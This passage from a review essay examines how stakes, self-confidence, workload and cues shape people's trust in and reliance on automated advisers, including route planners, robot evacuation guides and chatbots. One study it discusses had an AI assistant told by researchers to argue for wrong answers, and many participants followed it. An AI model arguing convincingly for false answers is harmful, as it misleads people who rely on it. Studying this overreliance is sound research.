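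The survey also asked about the risks of AI itself, and the clinicians' answers were unrelated to their trust. This is odd, because doubts about an adviser reduce trust in the 1995 model by Mayer and colleagues. One possible reason is that some of the clinicians' worries, such as accountability and the lack of protocols, were not about accuracy. A nurse can think a tool is accurate and still fear what will happen to her if she follows it and a patient is harmed. That possible loss helps determine how much trust she needs before relying on the tool.

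Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) varied the stakes in *Trustworthy FinAInce*. Their 285 American participants each read four stories about someone facing a financial decision and rated a piece of advice on each decision. The eight stories covered subjects such as travel insurance, credit card debt and long-term investing, and half of them involved larger or longer-lasting consequences. The advice came in the style of an AI assistant, a financial planner or an online forum.

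High stakes raised people's concern that the advice was harmful or misleading by 0.436 standard deviations, but lowered their trust by only 0.107. Intended reliance, meaning how comfortable people would feel following the advice, fell by 0.155, which would put an average participant below about 56 per cent of the original group. Whether people could judge the advice against an accepted financial principle affected intended reliance slightly more (0.178) than the stakes did.

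When Kapadia and colleagues adjusted for people's other opinions of the advice, the effect of stakes on trust disappeared. When they adjusted for trust as well, the effect of stakes on intended reliance shrank to 0.048, which could be chance. Trust and intended reliance were about as closely linked at high stakes as at low. This suggests that high stakes made people more worried about the advice, which lowered their trust and their intention to follow it. If high stakes also raised the level of trust people needed, people with equal trust would rely on the advice less when stakes were high, and there was little sign of that.

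But the wording of the trust question weakens this conclusion. It asked whether people would trust the advice *if they were in the situation described*. Someone who thinks an adviser perfectly competent, but would want near certainty before risking her home, might well answer no. Her answer would count as lower trust, even though only her requirement has changed, not her opinion of the adviser. Her trust has fallen as Mayer and colleagues define it, but not as Lee and See do. The researchers also collected all the ratings together, so the adjustments can't establish which opinion came first. Finally, the results for stakes average over all three styles of advice, not just the AI's.

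### Small sums of real money

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied the stakes but not the advice. They asked people six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and let some of them consult an AI. They chose questions that this AI nearly always got wrong. Some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for answering "I don't know". The others had no money at stake.

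People with money at stake asked for advice a little less often. In an experiment with 812 participants, about half of whom could use the AI, the average number of requests fell from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six, or about 9 per cent. In another with 843, where every question came with a reminder of the stakes, it fell from 5.27 to 4.53, or about 14 per cent. In a third experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Among people who were shown it, the share of correct answers rose from 7 per cent without money to 14 per cent with it, and the share of "I don't know" rose from 1 to 7 per cent. Among people who had no AI, "I don't know" made up more than a third of responses with or without money.

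A small effect is roughly what we should expect. With ten cents to win or lose, an answer is worth giving if it is more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment with 812 people, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Those who could use the AI averaged 75.9 without money at stake and 73.5 with it. If those ratings are anything like probabilities, most people were more confident than they needed to be to give an answer, even when money was at stake. They greatly overestimated how good the AI's answers were, and the ten-cent stake did little to correct this.

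Confidence barely changed, which also suggests that trust in the AI did not collapse. However, Marcoccia and colleagues did not ask about trust, and the confidence ratings cover answers that people worked out for themselves. It is unclear why people asked for less advice, since asking took only a moment and they could always ignore the reply. Some participants may have searched the web instead, which the researchers did not record. If many had, people without the AI should also have given more correct answers when money was at stake. Their share of correct answers rose from 28 to 33 per cent in one experiment, but did not rise in the other two.

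### When the machine competes with a person

Higher risk does not always make people rely less on automation. In *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, Lyons and Stokes (2011) had 40 people choose a route for a military convoy, using guidance from a human adviser and information from an automated map. The danger of attack was low, moderate or high. People followed the human less when the danger was high, which Lyons and Stokes interpret as a sign that people relied more on the map. However, participants reported no difference in their intentions to rely on the human or the map.

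Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn gave a similar task to 126 students in *In Automation We Trust?* (2016). The researchers thought the earlier experiment was too small and doubted whether the human's recommendations had been consistent across scenarios. This time, an intelligence officer on video recommended one route and the map recommended another. The students then rated their trust in each and the risk they had perceived. Those who perceived more risk trusted the officer more, with a coefficient of 0.23, but perceived risk made no difference to trust in the map.

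That result shows no drop in trust in the machine, but students may still have relied on it less. A student choosing between an officer and a map will rely on the map only if she trusts it more than the officer. If danger raises her trust in the officer, she needs more trust in the map before she will rely on it, even though her opinion of the map has not changed. Pearson and colleagues report only trust, not which route the students chose. They also asked about risk after the choice, so a student who had just followed the officer may have adjusted her ratings to fit that choice.

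Following a person's advice over an automated system's can be disastrous. Pearson and colleagues describe a 2002 collision between a passenger jet and a cargo plane. The automated systems on board directed one pilot to descend and the other to climb. The first pilot descended, but the second followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend as well.

Unlike most automated advice, the map in Pearson and colleagues' version showed the evidence itself, marking where roadside bombs had exploded and where insurgents were active. It "recommended" a route only in the sense that one route passed fewer of these places. If Lyons and Stokes's map worked the same way, a participant who followed it at high risk could see where the danger was and avoid it. That takes less trust than accepting a machine's recommendation without seeing the evidence.

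*Leading the Convoy* compares 126 students, apparently the same ones Pearson and colleagues studied, with 29 special operations members who did the same task. The soldiers saw less risk and found the task less demanding. If less perceived risk makes people readier to take advice, the soldiers should have followed the advisers more often than the students did. Instead, a significantly larger share of them chose a third route that neither the officer nor the map had recommended, presumably because they had better judgement of their own to rely on. The difference in perceived risk should be read with some caution, because the students' figures (a mean of 4.52 and a standard deviation of 1.79) are identical to those Pearson and colleagues give for their students' general disposition to trust. One of the two write-ups may have mislabelled a measure.

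### Which explanation each study can test

The studies differ so much in what their authors changed and measured that few of them bear on the choice between a rising requirement and falling trust:

| Study | Source of the risk | What the researchers measured | What they could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filiz and colleagues | Type of service | Choice | Less reliance, for either reason |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Small sums of money | Requests, answers, confidence | Less reliance, for either reason |
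| Lyons and Stokes | Danger of attack | Choice and intentions | Less reliance, for either reason |
| Ebinger and colleagues | Rain, swerves, threat to pay | Trust and reliance | Falling trust, but not its cause |
| Shamszare and Choudhury | Clinicians' own views | Trust and inclination to use AI | Either reason, but only as a correlation |
| Kapadia and colleagues | Imagined financial decision | Trust in that situation, intentions | A mixture of the two |
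| Pearson and colleagues | Students' own views | Trust | Falling trust only, as a correlation |

The largest effects also come from the studies that changed the most besides the stakes. Ebinger and colleagues changed the car's steering along with the weather, and Filiz and colleagues changed the entire task. When only the money at stake changed, the effect was modest.

### What a person can do instead

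The studies may disagree partly because they gave people different alternatives to the machine. The students in Germany could choose human experts, the drivers could take the wheel, and the people answering film questions could say "I don't know". Saying "I don't know" is safe, but experts and drivers can also make mistakes. In those cases, higher stakes reduce reliance on the machine only if they change how people compare it with the alternative, for example by making them trust a doctor more or fear a machine's mistakes more than a person's.

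The effect of higher stakes also depends on whether the advice is to take a risk or to avoid one. Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, studied warning systems, which give advice both by sounding and by staying silent. People can trust an alarm and its silence to different degrees, because false alarms undermine trust in the alarm and missed dangers undermine trust in its silence. Higher stakes should lower the trust people need to obey an alarm and raise the trust they need to rely on its silence. A worker who hears a gas alarm loses ten minutes if she leaves for nothing and perhaps her life if she wrongly stays, so she needs very little trust in the alarm to obey it. She needs a great deal of trust in its silence before she skips her own inspection.

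On this account, people should be more likely to follow automated advice as the danger grows when that advice urges caution. A map that marks bomb sites resembles a warning, which could explain why people turned to it more when Lyons and Stokes raised the danger. The driver on her way to hospital might likewise refuse a shortcut she doesn't know but obey a message that the road ahead is closed. A study that reports only "reliance on automation" could combine these two responses and find no overall effect.

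### How busy people are

Dangerous situations are often demanding as well, and workload affects trust and reliance separately. In the convoy task, students who found the work more demanding trusted the map less (coefficient −0.25). Pearson and colleagues suggest that judging whether a tool deserves trust takes effort, and that a busy person has less effort to spare. They also cite a study by Biros, Daly and Gunsch in which heavier workload went with more reliance on automation. Both can be true, since a busy person may trust a machine less and still hand work over to it. The clinicians also treated workload as important, linking the use of AI to how much work it would save them.

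Researchers who raise the stakes by making a situation harder therefore risk changing reliance in two directions. Heavy rain makes a crash more likely, which can lower reliance, but it also makes driving by hand more tiring, which can raise it. Workload can't explain every result, though. The choice between a 70 per cent algorithm and a 60 per cent expert was equally simple for scans and recipes, and the film questions were the same with and without money. The evidence from the convoy task is also weak, because answers to the workload questions were not very consistent with one another. One question was about physical effort, which means little to someone clicking a mouse.

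### Imagined and real losses

Most of the losses in these studies were imaginary. A student who chose doctors to read the scans gave up 40 cents on average and harmed nobody, so she was free to pick the option that felt more responsible. If the scan were her own, the same choice would raise her chance of a wrong diagnosis from 30 to 40 per cent, and she might think harder about the numbers. Or she might dread leaving her diagnosis to software even more, and choose the doctors with more conviction. Filiz and colleagues expected that paying eight euros instead of four would make no notable difference, but they left this for others to test.

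Results from studies that imposed a penalty or a danger are mixed too. Ebinger and colleagues cite work by Ezer, Fisk and Rogers in which people relied less on automated suggestions when wrong decisions carried a larger penalty, and a study by Perkins and co-authors in which riskier situations did not reduce reliance on navigation advice. Drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' own study believed they could lose pay, though everyone received the full amount afterwards.

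Chancey and colleagues propose that trust explains people's dependence on a machine only when they clearly have a choice about depending on it and face some risk if they do. People surveyed about a machine they have never used have neither the choice nor the risk. This may be why trust predicted clinicians' readiness to use AI so weakly, and it is a reason to be careful about treating their answers as evidence that people need more trust when the risk is higher.

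The film experiments met both conditions, though with only ten cents at stake per question, and the advice was the same whatever the stakes. But Marcoccia and colleagues did not measure trust in the AI. If they had also asked participants how often they expected the AI to be right, they could have checked whether people with money at stake trusted it less or just wanted to be surer before they used it.

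## Why people follow advice they do not trust enough, or refuse advice they trust

A driver can trust her route planner and still ignore it because she trusts her own knowledge of the roads more. If she gives the planner an 80 per cent chance of picking the faster road and herself 90 per cent, she will plan the route herself. If she is really right only 60 per cent of the time, she would do better to follow the planner. In an unfamiliar city she might give the planner 55 per cent and herself 50, and follow advice she hardly trusts.

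### Self-confidence

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) describes a "confidence vs. trust hypothesis", in which operators do a task by hand if their confidence in themselves exceeds their trust in the system, and rely on the system if their trust is higher. Calculating the required trust gives the same rule when an error is equally bad whether the person or the system makes it. Operators often rely on alarms too little, so the person and alarm together distinguish danger from safety less accurately than the alarm would alone.

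De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis (2003), in *The effects of errors on system trust*, studied how errors in route planning affect trust in the system, self-confidence and the allocation of control, meaning whether the person or the machine plans the route. It makes sense to study these together because an error by either the person or the machine can change who plans the route. Suppose a driver rates her trust in the planner at six out of ten and her confidence in herself at five, so she uses automatic mode. A bad automatic route lowers her trust in the planner to four, and she switches to manual. Then a bad route of her own lowers her self-confidence to three, and she switches back. A researcher who recorded only her trust in the planner could not explain the second switch.

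*Effect of indirect information on system trust and control allocation* (de Vries and Midden, 2008) reports two later experiments in which participants learned about a route planner from other users' opinions instead of from its errors. In the first experiment, they read a positive or negative evaluation endorsed by either a majority or a minority of users. Positive evaluations raised trust and negative ones lowered it, but neither changed how people chose between manual and automatic mode. The size of the endorsing group had no effect. In the second experiment, the screen no longer displayed the routes, and the size of the group affected both trust and the choice of mode.

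The choices in the first experiment did not change, as we would expect if the evaluations changed people's trust in the planner but not enough to cross their self-confidence. Someone who rates her own planning at eight will keep planning by hand when a good review raises her trust in the planner from five to seven. But self-confidence varies, so with enough participants, a few should have been close enough to switch. Either few participants were that close, or something besides trust decided the choice.

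Chatbot experiments show the effect of self-confidence more directly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, and rate their confidence in each answer. The participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. More confident people gave way less often, but this effect was mostly limited to people whose first answer was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that people with a correct answer would abandon it 82 per cent of the time if they were 50 per cent confident, and 60 per cent of the time if they were 90 per cent confident. For people whose first answer was wrong, the figures were 83 and 77 per cent. Confident people who were right may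 have known enough to recognise a false argument.

### Smoke, authority and the other way out

The best-known case of people following a machine that had given them little reason to trust it comes from a staged fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided 26 people to a conference room, and half of them saw it do the job badly. *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) reports that in those cases the robot, which a hidden researcher controlled, went into the wrong room and travelled in a circle twice before it arrived. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the doorway with exit signs through which they had come in.

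All 26 volunteers in the main experiment followed the robot. In smaller follow-up experiments, the researchers told some volunteers that the robot had broken down, or had it point towards a dark room blocked by furniture. In an interview published by R&D World, Paul Robinette said that 37 of the 42 volunteers across all the experiments followed the robot, two waited with it for further instructions and three left by the marked exit. So 11 of the 16 volunteers in the follow-up experiments must have followed it.

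The team suggested that the robot became an "authority figure" whom people were more likely to trust under the time pressure of an emergency, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the team considered. The volunteers may have known that they were in no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to complete the experiment. As young university students, they may also have trusted technology more than most people do. The robot had the same role, and the smoke was the same, for every volunteer, so the results don't show whether people followed it because of authority, urgency or politeness.

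The smoke also made the alternative, going back down the familiar hallway, seem worse. The researchers knew that way was safe, but the volunteers had to judge it by the smoke. Required trust is (*A* + *L*) / (*G* + *L*), where *A* is the value of the alternative, *G* the gain from good advice and *L* the loss from bad advice. Suppose reaching a clear exit is a gain of 10 and ending up in a dead end is a loss of 10. If the hallway is worth 8, a volunteer needs trust of 18/20, or 0.90, to follow the robot instead. If smoke makes the hallway seem worth −4, she needs only 6/20, or 0.30. A volunteer who thought the robot was equally likely to be right or wrong would therefore refuse it in a clear hallway and follow it in a smoky one.

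This does not explain why anyone would follow a robot towards a dark room full of furniture. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, thinks people believe that such machines "know more about the world than they really do". If he is right, the volunteers did trust the robot, and its poor tour of the building had not lowered their trust much. A robot that guides people badly to a conference room might still have a correct map of the fire exits. In the team's experience, only mistakes during the emergency itself put people off following the robot, and some followed it even then.

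### Using a robot without claiming to trust it

In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, three of the same researchers, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), measured both whether people used a robot guide and how much they said they trusted it. Online participants had to find their way out of two simulated mazes, and chose before each whether to have a robot guide them. In one experiment, 106 people could earn a one-dollar bonus per maze, which shrank after 30 seconds and was gone after 90. In another, 129 people imagined an emergency in which they had 60 seconds to get out alive. Some robots went straight to the exit. Others took a roundabout route or led people to the wrong corner and stopped, and a robot that failed in the first maze failed the same way in the second.

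The instructions gave participants nearly all the information they needed to work out how much they had to trust the robot before following it. People with a good robot typically earned about a dollar, people with a bad one nothing, and people who went alone about 50 cents. Following the robot therefore earned more on average than going alone if the robot had more than a 50 per cent chance of being good. In the emergency, people typically survived with a good robot and died with a bad one, and about half survived alone, so the threshold was again 50 per cent. Risking an imaginary life instead of a dollar did not change how much trust a participant needed, because going alone now risked a life too.

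People who had used a failing robot in the first maze behaved as follows:

| | Bonus | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the robot fail in the first maze | 60 | 60 |
| Chose it again for the second maze | 42 | 31 |
| Chose it again without saying that they trusted it | 20 | 10 |

The share of people who said they trusted the robot fell by 53 percentage points in both experiments, but many more kept using it when only a bonus was at stake than in the emergency. Robinette and colleagues conclude that people in low-risk situations may act as if they trust a robot even when they report little trust, and that reported trust matches behavior better when the risk is higher. The correlation between using the robot in the second maze and reporting trust in it was 0.42 with the bonus and 0.75 in the emergency (1 would be a perfect match).

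Participants' comments suggest that curiosity is a simpler reason for the mismatch. Of the 20 people who reused the robot for the bonus without saying that they trusted it, 12 said they were curious, as did eight of the ten in the emergency. They wanted to see what the robot would do, and a dollar was not enough to stop them. Only two in each group said the robot did better than they would have done alone. Most people who gave that reason said they did trust the robot, which makes sense if they were comparing it with themselves.

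The trust question also had problems. Participants answered it after the second maze, so anyone who had followed a bad robot again had just watched it fail a second time. The question asked whether they had trusted the robot when they decided, but the outcome would be hard to ignore. The researchers also grouped "trust was not involved in my decision" with "no". One person who followed a good robot said, as some philosophers do, that it was impossible to trust a machine, and another trusted the programmers but not the robot. A third, who refused a bad robot and explained that they trusted it *not* to find the exit, was counted as trusting it.

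People refuse advice from the same mixture of motives. After a robot had led 30 people playing for the bonus efficiently to the first exit, five turned it down for the second maze. Three of the five had no complaint about the robot and wanted to try the maze themselves, and two of these said they trusted it. In the emergency, only one person in 30 turned down an efficient robot. But for the first maze, before anyone had seen a robot perform, 70 per cent chose the robot in the emergency, against 85 per cent with the bonus. Many said they did not want to put their lives in the hands of a machine. That is a reason to require more than 50 per cent, because it treats dying through the robot's error as worse than dying through one's own. The emergency robot also looked different, with waving arms and emergency signs, so the stakes may not explain the whole gap.

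### Trust ratings that predict nothing until people see results

People in the mazes rated their trust after acting, but *Algorithm aversion?* (2022) reports an experiment in which participants rated it first. At a German university, 389 people forecast demand for a product in two countries from bar charts of the previous 14 weeks. The researchers told about half of them that advice would come from an algorithm and the rest that it would come from a colleague, but both groups saw the same advice. Before the first forecast, participants rated the adviser's competence, benevolence and integrity, and their willingness to depend on it, from 1 to 7. They then made a forecast, saw the advice and could revise their forecast.

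Each extra point of belief in a colleague went with about 0.10 more weight on the colleague's advice, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. Beliefs about the algorithm had no detectable relationship with the weight people gave its advice, although the two advisers got similar ratings overall and similar weight, with a median weight of 0.49 for the algorithm and 0.42 for the colleague. Only familiarity with algorithms for this kind of task was related to the weight on the algorithm's advice, and people who were more familiar gave it slightly less.

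After the first forecast, participants learned how far off they and the adviser had been. They then rated the adviser again and forecast demand in the second country. This time, their beliefs about the algorithm did predict how much weight they gave its advice, with each extra point in their rating predicting about 0.08 more weight. Perhaps the first ratings were little more than guesses, since people who have never seen an algorithm forecast demand still have to give a rating. The researchers analysed the algorithm and colleague groups separately, so part of the difference between them could be due to chance.

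Another result from the same experiment separates trust from reliance more sharply. For some participants, the advice was wrong by about 10.7 per cent, roughly as much as their own forecasts. Learning this cost both advisers dearly in trust:

| Adviser | Belief before | Belief after | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 5.09 | 3.65 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Colleague | 4.85 | 3.35 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

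Trust in the algorithm fell by nearly a point and a half, but people relied on it as much as before. Self-confidence may explain this, because the feedback showed participants that they were no better than the adviser. Averaging two equally good forecasts usually beats either one, so they had no reason to give the algorithm less weight. But the same reasoning applies to the colleague, whose advice lost more than a third of its weight. How participants compared themselves with the adviser therefore cannot fully explain their behaviour, since they responded differently to the same numbers when the adviser had a different label.

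### Assistants that are always wrong

Jones and colleagues designed their experiments to find out whether people learn when to stop listening. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's first answer. The researchers recorded how often people switched to its answer in that final conversation:

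| Experiment | Told the correct answers along the way? | Switched after four right answers | Switched after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 (106 people in conversations) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 (97 other people in conversations) | No | 38% | 48% |

Participants in the third experiment were randomly assigned to be told the correct answers or not, and the gap between 38 and 48 per cent is small enough to be due to chance. When participants were not told the answers, an assistant that had been wrong all four times was as persuasive as one that had been right every time.

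People had some awareness of the difference. At the end of the second experiment, they rated how often the assistant had said incorrect things, from 1 to 7. The assistant that had always been wrong scored 4.0 and the one that had always been right scored 3.0. But when people rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, the scores of 3.9 for the wrong assistant and 4.5 for the right one were too close to distinguish. Jones and colleagues suggest that people's awareness may have been too weak to change what they did. A trust threshold would also produce this result. People had little confidence on the final question of that experiment, averaging 23 on a scale from 0 for a guess to 100 for certainty, or about a 60 per cent chance of being right. An adviser that sometimes seems wrong is still worth following when the alternative is little better than tossing a coin.

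This explanation fails for the first experiment. Participants had just learned that the assistant had answered the first four questions wrong. They rated it 2.5 out of 7 for whether they would follow its advice in a real situation, yet 61 per cent took its answer to the fifth question. However unsure they were, the assistant's record gave them no reason to think it knew better.

People may follow an assistant they do not trust because its argument convinces them. In the third experiment, some participants saw only the assistant's answer, while others had a conversation with it. Among people who knew that the assistant had been wrong four times, 6 per cent switched when they saw only its answer and 21 per cent switched after a conversation. Someone who hears a convincing explanation of why a boat floats may change her mind about boats without changing her mind about the speaker. An experimenter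 will score her as relying on the assistant, even though her trust in it may have played no part. She has little protection when the explanation is false, as it was whenever the researchers told the assistant to defend a wrong answer.

### Whether these cases refute the comparison

A critic could say that the theory fails its simplest test. If people rely on an adviser when their trust exceeds what the risk requires, those who trust it more should rely on it more, and some people should stop relying on it when they lose trust. But people's beliefs about the forecasting algorithm did not predict how much weight they gave it, better reviews of the route planner did not change the choice of mode, and 20 people chose a robot that they would not say they trusted.

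A defender of the comparison could answer that each experiment left out part of it. A driver will rely on the planner only if she trusts it more than she trusts herself, so her trust in the planner alone won't predict her choice. The alternative to following the robot was a poor one, a hallway full of smoke. The maze participants rated their trust after the robot had failed a second time, and many were curious, a motive unrelated to reaching the exit. On this reading, the comparison is sound provided that researchers specify what else the person could do and how and when they measure trust.

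The defender is right about most of these cases, since the missing pieces are real and participants described them in several. The forecasting experiment is harder to explain. The researchers measured trust before the decision, kept the advice identical and gave people the same alternative, their own forecast, yet people's trusting beliefs predicted how much they relied on the colleague but not on the algorithm. The defender can reply that people were deciding how much weight to give the advice rather than whether to follow it, but that was true of the colleague's advice too.

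Anyone who is free to add a motive, a worse alternative or a hidden change in trust after seeing what people did can make the comparison between trust and perceived risk fit any result. They can say that a person who followed a robot she distrusted was curious, or that a person who refused a robot she trusted had more trust in herself. Some of these explanations will be true, but a theory that allows them after any result can't predict what people will do.

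Researchers can test whether people compare their trust in the advice with their confidence in themselves by measuring both before people choose. Immediately before each trip, they could ask drivers how likely the planner is to pick the faster road and how likely they are to pick it themselves, then pay them by the minutes saved so that switching out of curiosity could lose them money. Suppose a good review then raises the average estimate for the planner from 50 to 70 per cent. Drivers who put their own chance at 60 should switch to automatic mode, while those at 40 should already have been using it and those at 90 should keep choosing by hand. People are inconsistent, so a few exceptions would prove little. But if the drivers at 90 switched as often as those at 60, or if hardly anyone at 60 switched, the comparison would not explain their choices, and researchers could not explain the result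 away afterwards by saying that the drivers had been curious.

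## How a shortfall in confidence leads people to check

A driver who doubts her route planner can check its advice by looking at a traffic camera, studying the side road on the map, or calling her brother, who lives nearby. People could calculate whether a check is worth the effort, but they rarely do so before they start looking. One theory of what prompts them to check comes from research on persuasion, in which psychologists asked why people sometimes weigh an argument and sometimes just go by who is making it.

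### How sure people want to be

The *heuristic-systematic model*, which the psychologist Shelly Chaiken developed from her doctoral research in the 1970s, describes two ways of reaching a judgement. In *heuristic processing*, people notice a simple cue and apply a rule of thumb, such as "experts know best". In *systematic processing*, they study the information itself and think it through. A driver who takes a side road because all her friends use the planner that suggested it is relying on a cue. If she zooms in on the map and notices that the road passes a school at closing time, she is processing systematically.

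People start by judging from simple cues, which takes little effort. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, call this tendency the *least effort principle*. But people also want a certain degree of confidence, the *sufficiency threshold*, before they settle on a judgement. If the cues give them that much confidence, they stop. If not, they examine the information until they reach the threshold, provided they are able to.

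Suppose that on Sunday the driver wants to be 60 per cent sure that the side road is the better choice. The planner's good reputation makes her 70 per cent sure, so she takes the road without checking. On the way to hospital she wants to be 95 per cent sure, so the same reputation leaves her 25 points short and she has a reason to check. A shortfall can also come from lower confidence. If she had just read some bad reviews and felt only 50 per cent sure, she would have had a reason to check on Sunday too.

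Systematic processing takes time, attention and some knowledge of the subject, so wanting to check is not enough. Chaiken and Ledgerwood cite studies in which people under time pressure, or with little knowledge, relied on cues instead. Emergencies are therefore a difficult case for the theory. The driver on the way to hospital has strong reason to check but little chance to pull over, so she may rely on cues after all. Something similar may have happened to the volunteers who followed a robot through a smoke-filled building.

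Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, ran the first experiments. Students at the University of Massachusetts read an interview in which an administrator either praised undergraduates or insulted them. He then argued for an unpopular idea, such as sleeping much less than eight hours a night, and gave either two reasons or six. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, so they had cause to get it right. The others expected to discuss something else. Chaiken measured how far the interview moved their opinions on a 15-point scale:

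| Students expected to discuss | Extra effect of six reasons over two | Extra effect of a likeable speaker |
|---|---|---|
| The same topic | About 1.7 points | 0.6 points |
| A different topic | About 0.8 points | 1.4 points |

Students with something at stake responded mainly to the reasons and the rest mainly to the speaker, as the model predicts. This is weaker support for the model than Chaiken and Ledgerwood suggest. The 1.7 and the 1.4 are each unlikely to be due to chance, but the model predicts a difference between the two groups of students, and chance alone would produce one that large about a quarter of the time. The reading times are better evidence. Students who expected to discuss the topic spent longer on the interview and remembered more of its arguments, an average of 2.40 against 1.98.

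Chaiken found a clearer difference between groups in a second experiment, with 80 students in Toronto. They read about a plan to switch the university to three terms, either in 1981 or in 1985, when most of them would presumably have left. Among students given the 1985 date, a likeable speaker with one argument shifted opinions by 4.68 points, while an unlikeable speaker with five arguments shifted them by 2.18. Among those given the 1981 date, the unlikeable speaker did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. So there was good evidence from the start that people with little at stake go by cues, but weaker evidence that people with a lot at stake ignore them.

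### When the cue and the evidence disagree

In the model, people can keep using cues after they start examining the evidence. The model makes three predictions about what happens then, depending on how the cues and the evidence fit together.

When the cue and the evidence agree, both should count, which is called *additivity*. If the route planner is popular and the map shows a wide, clear road, the driver is more confident than either alone would have made her. When they conflict, the evidence should weaken or cancel the cue's effect, which is called *attenuation*. The planner's popularity no longer matters much if the map shows a level crossing. When the evidence is unclear, the cue should affect how she interprets it, which is called *bias*. A thin grey line on the map looks like a shortcut if everyone recommends the planner and like a farm track if nobody does.

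Chaiken and Maheswaran tested all three in 1994 with an invented telephone answering machine, the XT-100. Participants read a favourable description that supposedly came from either *Consumer Reports*, a respected magazine, or a shop's promotional leaflet. Its arguments were strong, weak or mixed. The researchers told some participants that their opinions would carry a lot of weight and that the machine would go on sale in their area, and told others the opposite.

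Participants with little reason to care went by the source, however good or bad the arguments were. Those with more reason to care relied only on the arguments when these conflicted with the source, and on both when they agreed. When the arguments were mixed, they thought about them carefully, but their thoughts leaned towards what the source had led them to expect. Checking may therefore fail to correct a mistaken first impression when the evidence is unclear, even if the person examines it at length.

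Higher stakes may also make people choosier about cues. In an experiment by Darke and co-authors, which Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe, students were told that a poll had found 80 per cent of their fellow students in favour of a new set of exams, or 80 per cent against, but saw no arguments. Students who would have to sit the exams gave more weight to a poll of 1,000 than to a poll of ten. Those whom the exams would never affect followed the majority whatever the size of the poll. Someone with a lot to lose might therefore check in a small way that no researcher would record, by asking herself how many reviews the planner's five-star rating is based on.

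### From persuasion to route planners

In a 2003 workshop paper, *Modeling the antecedents of system trust*, de Vries and Midden applied this model to trust in machines. A new user of a route planner has other people's opinions, which are easy to take in, and her own observations of the planner, which take more effort to interpret. The model predicts that she will settle for the opinions if the task doesn't matter much and consider both if it does. De Vries and Midden assumed that the size of the confidence gap driving this effort depends partly on the risk involved and the importance of the task.

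The original model of persuasion concerns confidence in a judgement, which differs from trust in an adviser because a person can be very confident that an adviser is bad. For example, a driver who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the planner is right about a road has little trust in it, but she is 90 per cent sure that she should ignore its advice. A driver who puts the chance at 50 per cent trusts the planner more but is much less sure what to do. If both want to be 80 per cent sure before they act, only the second driver should check the advice, but if they want to be 95 per cent sure, both should.

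A shortfall in trust therefore differs from a gap in confidence. Both drivers trust the planner too little to follow it, but on the milder threshold only one has a reason to look further. Treating the two gaps as one is reasonable for people who are inclined to accept the advice but are not quite sure enough, which may well describe most people who consult a planner. The assumption fails for people who have already decided not to trust it.

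De Vries and Midden avoided part of this difficulty by treating trust as the judgement that people are trying to reach. In their model, the user asks how far she can trust the planner, and the gap is between how sure she is of her answer, which could be "not at all", and how sure she wants to be. They explain which information goes into her trust, but leave open whether low trust makes her look for more of it.

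In the experiment, Dutch students played a dispatcher sending cars across London, using four route planners that looked identical but supposedly ran on different algorithms. Before seeing each planner's routes, the students read that either a majority or a minority of users endorsed it. Two planners always favoured main roads, and the other two picked routes at random from a set of alternatives. The students did not know London's traffic well enough to tell whether a route was fast, so they could see only how the planner behaved. On each trip they could stake credits, which supposedly doubled if the route beat those in a database and were lost if it did not. The students believed that their credits would decide their pay, but everyone was paid the same.

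Before using a planner, students trusted it more if a majority had endorsed it. By the end, the endorsement no longer affected trust in the planners with consistent routes, which de Vries and Midden call attenuation. For the planners with random routes, trust had fallen overall and the endorsement still affected it, which they call additivity.

The second label, additivity, is doubtful. The researchers had expected students to use the endorsement to make sense of routes that meant nothing by themselves, which sounds like bias. Additivity also requires the routes to agree with the majority's approval, and routes that look haphazard hardly do. Because the model makes three predictions, it can fit most patterns once the results are in, unless the researchers decide beforehand what counts as agreement, conflict and ambiguity.

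The experiment also could not show that risk makes people examine a machine more closely. Every student had credits to stake on every trip, so the stakes never varied, and nobody recorded how long students studied the routes or how sure they wanted to be. De Vries and Midden wrote that the data could not validate the model, and that an important next step would be to show that motivation decides whether people rely on simple cues or on evidence that takes more effort to assess.

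De Vries and Midden report 24 participants, but nearly all their statistical tests have degrees of freedom that match 32. One test fits 24, and the paper does not explain the mismatch. It may just be an error in the text, and the main effects are large, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the smaller ones.

A route planner that always prefers main roads is predictable, but it may still be slow. De Vries and Midden suggest that users who see a regular pattern assume there is a reason for it. If a planner keeps steering around one district, for example, they may suppose that it is avoiding traffic there, whether or not it is. Students who looked closely at the consistent routes could therefore have replaced other people's opinions, which were weak evidence of the planner's quality, with a pattern that had nothing to do with its quality.

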